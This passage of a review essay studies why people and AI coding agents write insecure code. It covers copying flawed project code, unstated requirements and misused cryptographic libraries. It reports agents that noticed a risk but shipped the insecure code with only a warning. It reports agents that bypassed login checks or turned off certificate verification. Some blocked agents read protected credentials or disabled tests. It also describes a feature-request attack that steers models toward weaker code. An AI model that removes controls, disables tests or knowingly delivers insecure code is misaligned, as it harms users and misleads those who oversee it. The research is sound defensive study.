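One of these tasks concerned OpenSC, a program for smart cards. The agent had to add two bytes to the end of a file path, which the code for another type of card already did. In the secure copy of the project, that code first checked that the path had room for them. GPT-5.6 Sol found this code, wrote that it was applying the block "verbatim", and produced safe code. In the insecure copy, the check was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol found the same function and followed it again, and its code crashed on the test input.

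The averages of 3.4 points for the backend tasks and 35.4 points for the C and C++ tasks come from different comparisons. The backend figure compares insecure neighbouring code with no neighbouring code. The C and C++ tasks depend on the surrounding project, so the researchers could only compare safe surroundings with unsafe ones. The same comparison for the backend tasks gives 7.8 points, which is still far below 35.4. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents copy more when they can't do the task without reading the existing code.

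The C and C++ result also applies only where the project already contains similar code to copy. The researchers started with 804 vulnerabilities whose fix changed a single function. Of these, 253 had similar-looking code elsewhere in the project, and the researchers examined about 50 of those by hand to choose their 20 tasks. If the rest of the 253 are like those 50, roughly one in eight of the 804 vulnerabilities has code elsewhere in the project that an agent could usefully copy.

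An earlier experiment in *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools, showed six models either vulnerable or repaired versions of functions from real software. Seeing the vulnerable version made the models only 1.0% to 5.5% more likely to reproduce the flaw, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect in the backend tasks was about the same size. Copied flaws seem to become a serious problem mainly when the project already contains code that does almost exactly what the agent has to do.

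### Telling agents to follow the project, or to beware of it

When Sun and colleagues repeated the tasks with an added instruction to follow the existing structure and style, agents copied both good and bad code more readily. GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbouring code doubled to 9 points, while secure neighbouring code helped all three agents more than before. In the C and C++ tasks, the gap between safe and unsafe surrounding code grew to between 39 and 55 points. The instruction is an ordinary one, and a project owner who wants consistent code has good reason to give it.

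A different instruction warned agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in its bugs. It narrowed the gap for every agent in the C and C++ tasks. In the backend tasks, it removed Claude Opus 5's loss and reduced GLM 5.3's, but made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Agents with this warning also gained less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style. They seem to have relied less on all existing code, when ideally they would have kept the safe parts and rejected the rest.

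A general reminder to follow good security practice helped too. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt when the surrounding C and C++ code was safe, but in only 68% of attempts when it was unsafe. Across the five agents, gaps of 11 to 32 percentage points between safe and unsafe surrounding code remained with either the warning or the reminder.

### Recognising the flaw afterwards

The researchers also questioned three agents about C and C++ code in which the agents had reproduced the original error. In one copy of the conversation, they asked the agent to review its work and say whether it contained any bugs. In another, they asked why it had written the code that way. On average, the agents identified the specific error in 69.9% of reviews. In 76.5% of explanations, they said they had followed code elsewhere in the project that had a similar flaw.

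The agents rarely mentioned the error unless someone asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about it in 11.8% of its flawed solutions and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

The reviews are good evidence that the agents usually had the relevant knowledge, because vague warnings and unrelated bugs did not count. Older models such as GPT-4o could also find flaws in their own code, spotting 70 of 89 in *Broken by Default* (2026). But this doesn't establish that agents can tell safe code from unsafe code. Sun and colleagues asked only about flawed code, and being asked suggests that there may be something to find. An agent that reported a missing check in every function would also have scored well.

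The explanations call for more caution, because a model composes them afterwards, from a conversation that still shows which files it opened. It could therefore give a plausible account of copying without access to what produced the code. People's accounts of their own work have a similar weakness. Acar's participants thought aloud while programming and mentioned security in 21% of the tasks, but in interviews afterwards they said they had considered it in 60%. Some of them may have thought about it silently, but the interviewer's question probably prompted some of those answers.

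This study has better evidence of copying than the agents' own accounts. Their code changed when the researchers changed the similar code, and in both OpenSC runs, GPT-5.6 Sol said what it was going to copy before writing anything. It is much less clear why the agents left out the safety checks. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents may put consistency with the project ahead of security, but it is just as possible that the agents didn't consider security until somebody asked. If an agent noted the danger while working and copied the code anyway, that would support Sun and colleagues' explanation. The closest evidence in the study is the few warnings from the two Claude models.

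### Unsafe patterns learned in training

Agents also draw on code from outside the project. A language model learns to program largely by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of existing code, much of it from public projects. Where programmers usually do something in an unsafe way, the unsafe way becomes the most likely continuation. *Broken by Default* proposes that models leave out a particular check when a C program reserves memory because most C code on the internet leaves it out too.

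According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), models asked for code that uses AES, a standard encryption cipher, reproduce a version from their training data that uses "ECB mode". This mode encrypts identical blocks of data identically, which reveals patterns in the original. Fischer and colleagues found the same flaw in the most widespread insecure encryption snippet, which appeared in 18,000 apps. Models can also memorise actual passwords and keys.

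A resemblance like this doesn't prove that the training data caused the flaw. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested the link directly in *Quality In, Quality Out*. They further trained a small open model, the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, on 4.4 million Python functions, 5% of which a static analyser had flagged for security or other quality problems. They trained a second copy on the same data without the flagged functions and those with syntax errors. Both copies then wrote the same 551,641 functions. The analyser flagged 5.85% of the first copy's output and 2.16% of the second's, and the two did about equally well on correctness.

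Removing the bad examples therefore prevented more than 60% of the flagged code. The researchers used the same analyser to choose which functions to remove and to grade the results, so they didn't measure flaws that it can't detect. Some flags don't concern security, although 582 of the analyser's 686 rules do. Both copies of the model had already been trained on much more code, which the researchers did not clean, and this may explain some of the remaining flaws.

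Smaller experiments had similar results. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) found that extra training on code without vulnerabilities made models' code more secure and no less useful. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered code, and only the one trained on filtered code tried to write a database query safely. But they used just five prompts and most of the resulting code didn't work, so their study adds little evidence.

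Outsiders cannot run such an experiment on the models behind most of today's agents because they have no access to the training data. Developers may filter out insecure code before training, as Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) note in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, but outsiders don't know how much the data contained or how much the developers removed. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on training data and code quality and concluded that the field still needs controlled tests of cause and effect.

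The most direct sign of this kind of copying in current models is that GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced projects' original code on LSCBench, including the vulnerabilities. A model can also be influenced by both its memory and the surrounding code. In the ETH Zurich study, GLM 5.3 mentioned recalling the original code in 64% of its C and C++ attempts, but similar code in the project still affected what it wrote.

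### How far agents resemble people who copy

Both the agents and Acar's participants copied working code, checked only that it still worked, and kept its flaw. Both wrote safer code when the source was safer, even though nobody had asked for security.

But people often copied because they couldn't write the code themselves. Many participants who had only books or the official documentation correctly explained the safe solution but couldn't turn it into a working program. Agents seldom lack that skill. In the backend tasks, they needed no example, and a one-sentence reminder about security made their code substantially safer.

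Code in the agent's own repository also has an authority that a stranger's post on Stack Overflow lacks, because an agent is usually right to follow the conventions of the project it is working on, and an unsafe habit in that project looks like any other convention.

Neither experiment shows that pressure to finish causes copying. Acar and colleagues saw people turn to snippets as time ran out, but they did not compare short deadlines with long ones. Sun and colleagues varied the surrounding code and the instructions, but not the tests or time limits. An agent might copy just as much without tests or a deadline.

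Models may also share mistakes more widely than people do, because their developers train them on similar data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and the models made broadly the same errors. If models do share mistakes this widely, a second model is a poor check on the first. Newer results from LSCBench are more encouraging, since one model often avoided a mistake that another made.

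People who paste code from the web do not set a high standard for security. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists a study that found fewer vulnerabilities in code written by a language model than in code from Stack Overflow.

Sun and colleagues worry that each flaw an agent copies will become a template for the next agent, making the project steadily less secure. They tested only one step of this process. Repairs could spread the same way, since new code was safer when the code around it was safe. The researchers advise developers to fix known vulnerabilities in a project before giving an agent more work on it.

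## Security requirements nobody states and cryptographic libraries that are hard to use

Programmers and models also write insecure code when they have nothing unsafe to copy. Sometimes nobody told them the task needed a protection, and sometimes they tried to add one but misused the library. Much of the evidence on both problems comes from research on cryptographic code, which has covered human programmers for over a decade and now covers models too.

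### Encryption that decrypts correctly and still leaks

The AES cipher encrypts one block of 16 bytes at a time with a secret key. For anything longer, the program also needs a mode, which is a rule for handling successive blocks. In ECB mode, it encrypts each block separately:

`C[i] = E(M[i])`

Here `M[i]` is a block of the message, `E` is encryption with the key, and `C[i]` is the encrypted block. Decrypting each block gives back the original message, so a test that encrypts a message and decrypts it again will pass.

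Suppose the shop encrypts a file in which each block records whether one customer has paid. Every "paid" block looks the same once encrypted, and so does every "unpaid" block. A thief who knows that Ada Park paid can work out everybody else's status without the key.

CBC mode avoids this by combining each block with the previous encrypted block (⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit):

`C[i] = E(M[i] ⊕ C[i-1])`

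The first block has no predecessor, so the program supplies a starting value, the initialisation vector, which should be random and new for every message. If the programmer uses a fixed value, such as all zeros, the same message always produces the same encrypted text. Decryption still works, and a fixed vector even removes a source of errors, because a random one has to be stored with the message to recover the first block.

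*An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) describes the standard cryptographers use to judge such leaks. An attacker submits two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one and guesses which it was. The attacker may submit many pairs, and the encryption is secure if the guesses are no better than chance. The attacker can defeat ECB with a single pair by submitting one message with two identical blocks and one with two different blocks, then checking whether the encrypted blocks match. The attacker can defeat a fixed initialization vector by first submitting a pair in which both messages are the same, then pairing that message with a different one and checking whether the output has changed.

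Java makes the unsafe choice easy. A programmer who writes `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` gets the unsafe ECB mode, because the library defaults to ECB when no mode is specified. To get CBC, the programmer has to write `Cipher.getInstance("AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding")`.

### Password storage that works at login

A website should store only a hash of each user's password. A hash function turns a password into a fixed-length string from which nobody can directly calculate the password. When a user logs in, the server hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

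A thief who copies the database can still hash a long list of likely passwords and look for matches. A good design slows this search in two ways. It adds a salt, a random value that differs for each user, so the thief has to start again for every user. It also uses a deliberately slow function, such as bcrypt or PBKDF2, which repeats the calculation thousands of times. For example, if a shop uses a fast hash without salt, a thief can check a million passwords against all its customers with a million hash calculations. If the shop has 1,000 customers, each with a different salt, and repeats the hash 10,000 times, the same search takes ten trillion calculations.

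An ordinary test registers a user and then logs in, so it passes whether the site stores a salted slow hash of the password, an unsalted fast hash or the password in plain text.

### Programmers who tried and got it wrong

Egele and colleagues built a tool that reads an app's compiled code and traces where its keys and other cryptographic inputs come from. It checks six rules, which forbid ECB mode, fixed initialisation vectors, fixed keys, fixed salts, fewer than 1,000 repetitions when turning a password into a key, and fixed seeds for random numbers. Of 11,748 Android apps that used cryptographic libraries, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one rule. They assume that programmers who encrypt data want to protect it, so these are mostly failed attempts at security. The figure counts apps, though, and an app's cryptographic code may come from a third-party library.

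Certificate checking failed in a similar way. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) tested whether programs would connect to an impostor that presented a self-signed certificate or a genuine certificate for a different website. Chase's Android banking app connected, as did payment libraries from Amazon and PayPal and most of the payment modules for several online shopping carts.

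Amazon's library had this flaw because somebody tried to turn the check on but used the wrong value. The library used cURL, a common library for transferring data, and set the option for checking the server's name to `true`. The option takes a number, and the right value is 2. The programming language converted `true` to 1, which disabled the check without any error. PayPal's programmers made the same mistake while repairing an earlier one. Georgiev and colleagues called the interface "almost perversely bad". cURL's author, Stenberg (2012), attributed that verdict to this one option in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, a mailing-list post named after the paper. Georgiev and colleagues also found programmers who had deliberately switched the check off, but they blamed most of the flaws on confusing libraries.

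In 2016, Nadi and colleagues studied why cryptographic libraries are hard to use. They read the top 100 questions about cryptography on Stack Overflow, examined 100 projects and questioned a few dozen developers. According to *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017), the main obstacles were poor documentation, too little knowledge of cryptography and badly designed libraries. The developers wanted code templates, better examples and tools that catch common mistakes.

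In 2017, Acar and another group of colleagues compared five Python libraries by having 256 programmers use them for short encryption and certificate tasks. Simple libraries helped, but programmers also needed documentation with secure, easy-to-use examples. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) recount in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* that for most of the libraries, fewer than 80% of the solutions were secure. In 20% of the working solutions, participants wrongly believed that their code was secure.

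Such studies miss programmers who never use the library. Naiakshina and colleagues cite an analysis of Android apps in which 53.8% of all the apps did not use the encryption library at all, and 17% of those that used encrypted web connections contained dangerous code. An easier library doesn't help a programmer who hasn't thought of encrypting the connection.

### Students who could explain hashing but didn't use it

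Naiakshina and colleagues at the University of Bonn tested whether programmers store passwords insecurely because they lack the skill or because they don't think of security. In the 2017 study, 20 computer science students had a working day to add user registration to a partly built social network. Half received instructions to store the passwords securely. The other half believed the study was about how easy Java frameworks are to use, and their instructions did not mention security. Half of each group used Spring, a framework with a ready-made function for storing passwords safely. The rest used a framework in which they had to put the protection together themselves.

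None of the ten students who weren't asked to store passwords securely protected them at all, while seven of the ten who were asked at least hashed them. Yet in interviews afterwards, nine students in the first group showed at least a basic understanding of hashing, and six could also explain salting. One of them said the task had seemed to be "just to store information in tables". A student in the second group could explain neither hashing nor salting, but stored the passwords well by using Spring's function.

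An earlier pilot provided even better evidence that some students had the skill. After finishing the task, they answered survey questions about secure password storage, and some then went back and added it to their code without being asked. Time may also have mattered. The researchers had announced that the task would take four to five hours, and students who needed longer became frustrated and gave up, leaving code that neither worked nor was secure. This is weak evidence that deadlines make code less secure, because the pilot had only seven students and no comparison group with more time.

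The 2018 study extended the experiment to 40 students and counted any hashed password as secure. None of the 20 students who weren't asked for security met that standard, compared with 12 of the 20 who were. Only two of the students who weren't asked tried to protect the passwords. One of them had working protection but accidentally deleted some code, couldn't repair it and submitted a version without it.

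The students who weren't asked for security gave different reasons. Eight said they hadn't known that hashing and salting were important for passwords, and two wrongly believed their passwords were already secure. Of the eight others who made no attempt, three said functionality mattered more to them, two said security was not part of the task, and three said they knew of the need but gave no reason. Some may have claimed knowledge to avoid embarrassment, or ignorance to avoid explaining themselves, so the exact split is uncertain.

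Even when directly asked to store passwords securely, some students put finishing the feature first. Six never tried to protect the passwords, and all six blamed technical difficulties. One wrote that database errors had left no room to focus on secure storage.

In this experiment, copying code from the web helped. All 12 students who stored passwords securely had pasted security code, and most of them had found pages with good, current examples. Acar's Android programmers, who had not been asked for security, often pasted unsafe snippets that made an error go away. Asking for security probably changed what the Bonn students searched for, and therefore what they found to copy.

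Spring's ready-made function helped only students who looked for it. Among the students who were asked for security, all those who used the function scored 6 out of 7 on the researchers' scale, while those who had to build the protection themselves scored between 2 and 6. Students who weren't asked for security did no better with Spring than without it.

### Freelancers and a follow-up request

Many of the students said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers online, for 100 or 200 euros each, to write the registration code for a sports photo-sharing site. They explicitly asked about half of the freelancers to store passwords securely.

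The table covers the first code each freelancer sent, except for one freelancer who suspected it was a study. "Good practice" means scoring at least 6 of the 7 points on the same scale, which requires a random salt and a slow hash; nobody scored 7.

| First submission | Asked for security | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3 | 14 |
| Base64 or reversible encryption | 5 | 3 |
| Weak or badly salted hash | 8 | 2 |
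| Good practice | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 21 |

Base64 writes data in ordinary characters, and anyone can reverse it without a key. One freelancer defended using it by saying, "It is very tough to decrypt". Almost all of the freelancers who used encryption built the key from the site's name.

Eighteen freelancers, including the one who suspected a study, had submitted code that stored the password in plain text. They then got a message asking them to store it securely. Twelve switched to a hash, but only four of them followed good practice. The other six used Base64 or reversible encryption. Half of the 18 took about three hours or less. One called it "a piece of cake" and spent ten minutes adding an unsalted MD5 hash, which is outdated and very fast to compute.

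With the request, plain text fell from 14 submissions to three, but good practice rose only from two to five. The request got most people to try, so the missing requirement was part of the problem, but many of them still failed because they didn't know how to do it well. Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, they could measure the request's effect without relying on participants' accounts of their thinking.

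One weakness is that freelancers could turn the job down. At 100 euros, 11 of 31 accepted when the description asked for security, compared with 12 of 18 when it didn't. The group asked for security may therefore have included a larger share of people who were comfortable with it, which would exaggerate the effect of asking. The student results partly ease this concern, because the researchers assigned students to groups in the laboratory and found an even larger effect.

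### Models and the same libraries

In 2024, Mousavi and colleagues gave ChatGPT programming tasks that called for Java's security libraries. About 70% of its programs misused them, and for some tasks every program did. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tasks with GPT-5.5 and an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The 12 types of task included encryption, deriving a key from a password and checking a server's certificate. Each type had three wordings, and each model wrote 30 programs for every wording. The researchers counted a program as valid if it compiled and used the right library, then looked for misuse with a static analyser and by hand.

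When the prompt gave only the task, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's valid programs and 58.5% of Llama's contained cryptographic misuse. GPT-5.5 made no detected mistakes in digital signatures or random numbers, where Egele's sixth rule applies, but many in deriving and storing keys and in opening secure connections. Those tasks require several choices that the description doesn't specify, such as the salt, the number of repetitions and whether to check the server's name. Lu and colleagues therefore attribute much of the misuse to incomplete specification. They tested single answers with GPT-5.5's reasoning turned off, so an agent using the same model might do better.

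They then added an instruction to write secure, modern code and avoid outdated algorithms and modes. Misuse fell by 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5, to 17.7%, but by only 5.2 points for Llama, to 53.3%. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) also found that security prompts helped GPT-4 more than its predecessors.

More specific help did more. In further runs, the researchers searched a collection of reference material and put the five most relevant pieces into each prompt:

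| Material added to the prompt | Misuse, GPT-5.5 | Misuse, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| Library documentation | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| Secure code examples | 10.5% | 21.4% |
| Descriptions of common mistakes | 0% | 29.5% |

Like the programmers in the studies by Nadi and Acar, the models seemed to benefit more from examples than from documentation, although 12 types of task are too few to rank the sources reliably. GPT-5.5's zero is striking because each description only briefly explained one mistake and how to avoid it. The model could evidently write the safe code once it knew which mistake to look for. But the descriptions came from the same list of mistakes that the researchers used for grading, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle mistakes missing from that list. GPT-5.5 also failed to produce a valid program slightly more often with the descriptions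 than with the secure examples.

Some evidence from inside models also suggests that they have knowledge they don't use. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) compared models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, on 48,000 pairs of programs that did the same job, one with a cryptographic mistake and one without. For each model, the researchers combined the differences into a single adjustment and applied it while the model wrote new code. The share of secure code rose by 5 to 15 percentage points across five models, without further training. The adjustment adds no facts about cryptography in words, so the models probably already had at least some of the ability to write the safe version.

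*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) found that models repeat familiar human errors in Rust and also call library functions that don't exist. People rarely make this second mistake. It is less dangerous than a fixed key, because the program won't compile until somebody removes the call.

Evaluations can miss the effect of leaving a security requirement unstated if their prompts include it. In tests by Morkonda and colleagues, every prompt meant to test for poorly protected passwords told the model to hash them, and some named bcrypt. Good results on those prompts show that a model can follow the instruction, but not that it would hash passwords without being told to.

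### Asking a person and asking a model

| Author and standard | Insecure when not asked | Insecure when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Students, any hash accepted | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Freelancers, any hash accepted | 17 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Freelancers, good practice required | 19 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| GPT-5.5, no known misuse | 36.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.3, no known misuse | 58.5% | 53.3% |

A request removed about half of GPT-5.5's failures, and a similar share of the freelancers' failures if any hash is accepted. But Lu and colleagues also counted broken hash functions, fixed salts and too few repetitions as misuse, so the stricter standard gives a fairer comparison. By that standard, most of the freelancers still failed after a request, as Llama did, while GPT-5.5 improved much more.

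This doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 is better than a freelancer at noticing an unstated requirement. Lu's tasks asked for encryption or certificate checking by name, so security obviously mattered, while the freelancers had to realise that a registration form involved security at all. Wu and colleagues found that on larger projects, where the danger is also less obvious, most agents' code remained insecure even with a reminder. A direct comparison would give a model the freelancers' half-built website and both sets of instructions.

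People also react to a request in ways that models generally don't. One freelancer asked for another 20 euros to add password protection. Five asked the client which hash function to use. Another asked whether to store the passwords securely at all, but sent a plain-text version while the researchers were asleep, before they could reply. A client who uses a model can ask for secure storage in one sentence, but still has to know that it is needed.

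### Whether an omission counts as a shortcut

A programmer who never saw a security requirement could reasonably object to having insecure code called a "shortcut", because taking a shortcut suggests knowing that there is a longer way. One freelancer, when told that the passwords needed protection, replied, "I cannot find it in requirements". Lu and colleagues make a similar case for models, whose prompts often don't specify the algorithm or the necessary checks. On this view, the client wrote an incomplete specification and the programmer or model followed it.

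The unprotected password table is still an insecure shortcut as defined earlier, whatever its author knew. But an author who never considered hashing did not skip it to finish sooner, so stating the requirement would help more than extending the deadline.

The objection is more convincing for the syft task, where the models had no instruction to keep the password out of the reports, than for password hashing. Hashing is standard practice for any website with a login, so a client who hires a professional can expect it without asking.

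Some students did know that passwords needed protection but prioritized the feature, so they took a shortcut even in the everyday sense of the word.

Pressure to finish may also keep a programmer from noticing an unstated requirement. In a second study from 2017, Acar and colleagues gave 307 GitHub users a short task, completing a function that stored login details. The instructions did not ask for security, yet 162 stored the details securely and only 17.4% used plain text. In the Bonn experiment, where password storage was a small part of a day's work, none of the students who weren't asked for security stored passwords securely. The GitHub users were more experienced, which could explain some of the difference. But a programmer who spends hours getting a database to connect also has less attention left for how the password is stored.

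Researchers can test whether a model can identify a security requirement that the prompt doesn't state. They can ask one copy of the model, before it writes any code, to list the protections the task needs, and have another copy do the task without that question. If the first copy lists password hashing and the second stores passwords in plain text, the model can identify the requirement but didn't apply it unprompted.

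## What happens when a security control stands in the way of a working feature

A program can lack a protection because nobody thought to add one, or because its author removed one that stopped a feature from working.

Suppose the agent has written the safe order lookup, but the call to the payment service's test server fails because the server uses a self-signed certificate. The agent can clear the error at once by setting `verify=False`, which turns off certificate checking, much as the Android programmers did when they pasted in code that accepts any certificate. It could instead save the test server's certificate in a file and have the program trust that one certificate during tests, but this takes more steps and the tests pass either way. If the agent chooses `verify=False`, the setting is still there when the shop starts taking real payments. No test fails because the check is missing,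 so nothing prompts the agent or the shop owner to restore it.

People often call this pressure to finish. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) uses "pressure" to mean a conflict that builds up during a task as following the rules makes the goal harder or impossible to reach, and doesn't treat it as a mental state. If such pressure causes much of agents' insecure code, security flaws should be especially common where a control blocked the feature, and agents should behave more safely when they can stop without finishing.

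### The causes of 1,186 flaws

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) looked for causes of insecure code in software that was already online. In vibe coding, a person describes an application in ordinary language and an agent writes nearly all of it. The researchers searched GitHub for traces left by Claude Code and by Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. They kept 9,041 projects in which an agent had made the first saved change and at least 90% of all changes and lines. Of these, 984 were web applications that anyone could visit, from which they picked 200 at random.

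Two agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 reports. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 2,125 possible flaws. Another agent checked whether an attacker could reach each one and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which reduced the list to 1,287. Two researchers then checked these by hand and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. They found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 applications, and two thirds of the flaws were high or critical severity. Two outside experts who audited 20 of the applications without seeing the results found no flaws the method had missed.

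To work out how each flaw arose, two researchers read the code, its comments and the change that introduced it. They ended up with eight patterns in three groups:

| Group | Pattern | Flaws | Share of all flaws | High or critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature first (23.1%) | Insecure design meant for a demo | 174 | 14.7% | 79% |
| | Fix that removed or bypassed a control | 100 | 8.4% | 77% |
| Missing knowledge (63.4%) | Security rule that nobody stated | 658 | 55.5% | 58% |
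| | Security step left to the user | 72 | 6.1% | 67% |
| | Invented technical facts | 13 | 1.1% | 62% |
| | Insecure instruction from the user | 9 | 0.8% | 100% |
| Lost context (13.5%) | Protection not applied everywhere | 110 | 9.3% | 66% |
| | Temporary code that nobody finished | 50 | 4.2% | 90% |

One of the demo designs stores login tokens, which give access to a user's account on another service, in the browser. The application first passes them through this function:

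```typescript
private encrypt(text) {
  return btoa(text) // Base64, for demo
}
```

Despite its name, the function only converts the token to Base64 without encrypting it, so any script that runs on the page can read it. No error had forced the agent to do this, and the design only had to look right in a demonstration.

One application used Supabase, a hosted database and login service, and the login service returned an error. The fix added a second way to log in that bypassed the service and accepted credentials hardcoded in the program. This restored access to the application but also let in anyone who found those credentials. Other fixes of this kind relaxed the rules on which websites may send requests to the server, or disabled a check that had blocked an operation.

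The 23.1% depends on what the two researchers could infer. Their labels agreed well before they discussed them, but it is rarely clear from code why its author made a choice. The comment "for demo" suggests that the agent put the feature first. Without it, the researchers might have labeled the same function as breaking an unstated rule. The "missing knowledge" group is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes every flaw that broke an unstated rule, regardless of what the agent knew. It would have covered the Bonn students who stored passwords in plain text even though they could explain hashing.

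It is also unclear which flaws belong here and which come from lost context. One application had a comment to add password verification later and "just log them in" for now, but nobody added it. The agent forgot the check, but it had also put the feature first. If all 50 unfinished pieces of temporary code were counted as putting the feature first, the share would rise to 27.3%. Counting only flaws of high or critical severity also gives a share of about 27%.

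### Replaying 70 of the flaws

Deng and colleagues then tested whether agents would make the same mistakes again. They chose 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to add the same functionality, without mentioning the security issue. The baseline set-up used the mid-sized model GPT-5.6-Terra with a standard harness and a short request like one a non-expert would write. Seven other set-ups each changed one part of the baseline. They ran each set-up three times on each flaw, 1,680 runs in total, and checked every result by hand.

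The flaw returned in 434 runs, or 25.8%. The table shows the rate under each set-up, for all flaws and for the three most relevant patterns.

| Change from the baseline | All 70 flaws | Fix that removed a control (9) | Demo design (14) | Unstated rule (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 48.1% | 31.0% | 24.2% |
| Request says "ready for production" | 11.0% | 25.9% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Harness has added security instructions | 11.9% | 25.9% | 11.9% | 9.1% |
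| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% | 33.3% | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | 40.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 26.2% | 37.0% | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 39.5% | 40.7% | 42.9% | 40.9% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% | 55.6% | 54.8% | 36.4% |

In the baseline, fixes that removed a control came back more often than any other pattern, in 13 of 27 runs (48.1%), but those runs involve only nine flaws. Across all eight set-ups, these flaws returned in 38% of runs and flaws involving unstated rules in 24%, so the difference doesn't depend on the baseline alone, though it still rests on the same nine flaws. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of the obstacle, which would have required running the same tasks with and without the error that led to the fix.

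Asking for code "ready for production" prevented more than half of the recurrences, even though the request names no security rule. It helped most with the unstated rules, so the agent must often have known those rules and not applied them. The request may have led the agent to apply them by setting a higher standard for finished work, or the word "production" may simply have reminded it of security. The request did not help when the user's own instructions were insecure. Those flaws came back in three of 12 runs, compared with one of 12 in the baseline.

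Detailed technical instructions nearly doubled the rate. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed these instructions more literally and relied less on its own judgement about security. They advise users not to add technical details they don't fully understand.

The stronger model was no safer than the baseline overall. It made fewer mistakes that put the feature ahead of security (20 in 69 runs, compared with the baseline's 26), but slightly more mistakes of other kinds. Chance also affected the results, since the three identical attempts did not all end the same way in 22% of the combinations of flaw and set-up.

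### Naming the risk and leaving it in

In 90 of the 434 flawed runs (20.7%), the agent named the risk but still delivered the insecure code, so ignorance of the danger can't explain those flaws. The agent often added a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix.

The reviews by Sun and colleagues suggest that agents may recognise a danger without writing about it, so the true share could be higher. A warning is sometimes the right response, for instance when only the user can supply a valid certificate, but it is less useful when the user can't judge it, as often happens in vibe coding. Deng and colleagues therefore suggest that a harness should not let an agent finish while a risk the agent has named remains.

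The paper doesn't report how often agents named the risk in the 1,246 runs that avoided the flaw, so readers can't tell whether an agent that notices a danger is more likely to deal with it.

A model can also leave out a security rule that it was given. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, the model Kimi-2.6 wrote programs to reassemble split network messages, using notes that included a rule about overlapping pieces. Three of its programs passed every public test but did not implement the rule, and 22 of 25 attacks on them succeeded. The tests checked for correct reassembly but not whether the programs rejected bad messages.

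Human engineers also put off security when they work with AI. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) found in interviews that engineers who could name common vulnerabilities and describe good practice left security out of their first requests to AI assistants, expecting to deal with it in review. If the agent then leaves the problem to the user in a comment, each is relying on the other to fix it.

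### Agents that cannot finish

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of pressure most directly, by making tasks impossible. It took 102 bugs that an agent could normally repair and changed the environment so that, for example, the agent could no longer save its edits. Eight models tried the tasks, with a limit of 80 steps, and could end a run at any point by reporting that they had not verified their work.

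When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agents gathered enough evidence to establish this in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and a third of the runs used up all 80 steps. In 3.89% of the runs, the agent tried something unsafe, such as reading protected credentials or disabling existing tests, always after it had enough evidence that it was stuck. The rate of unsafe attempts was 18% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and about 4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

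Chen and colleagues repeated the runs after giving the agents a tool for handing the task to a human and instructions on when to use it. The share of runs with an unsafe attempt fell to 0.68%. Because the tasks and obstacles were the same, this is good evidence that the lack of an accepted way to stop had caused most of the attempts, though the instructions may account for part of the improvement. The researchers counted unsafe actions but did not check finished code for vulnerabilities. Also, most blocked agents wasted time without doing anything unsafe.

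Smaller obstacles can also make an agent less likely to follow rules. In a travel-planning test by Jiang and Tang, agents broke more of the user's requirements when tasks ran past fifty steps or when tools returned random errors. Long tasks also give a model more text to keep track of, so some of the increase may come from lost context.

### Requirements that compete with security

A feature request can lead a model to write less secure code without causing any error. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Usability as a Weapon*, studied this as an attack in which an outsider submits an innocent-looking feature request and a developer passes it to a model. They tested four models, including GPT-5.2-chat and Gemini 3 Flash, on 75 short programming tasks. An attack succeeded if the new code still worked but failed a security check that the model's original code had passed.

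| Type of added requirement | What it asks for | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
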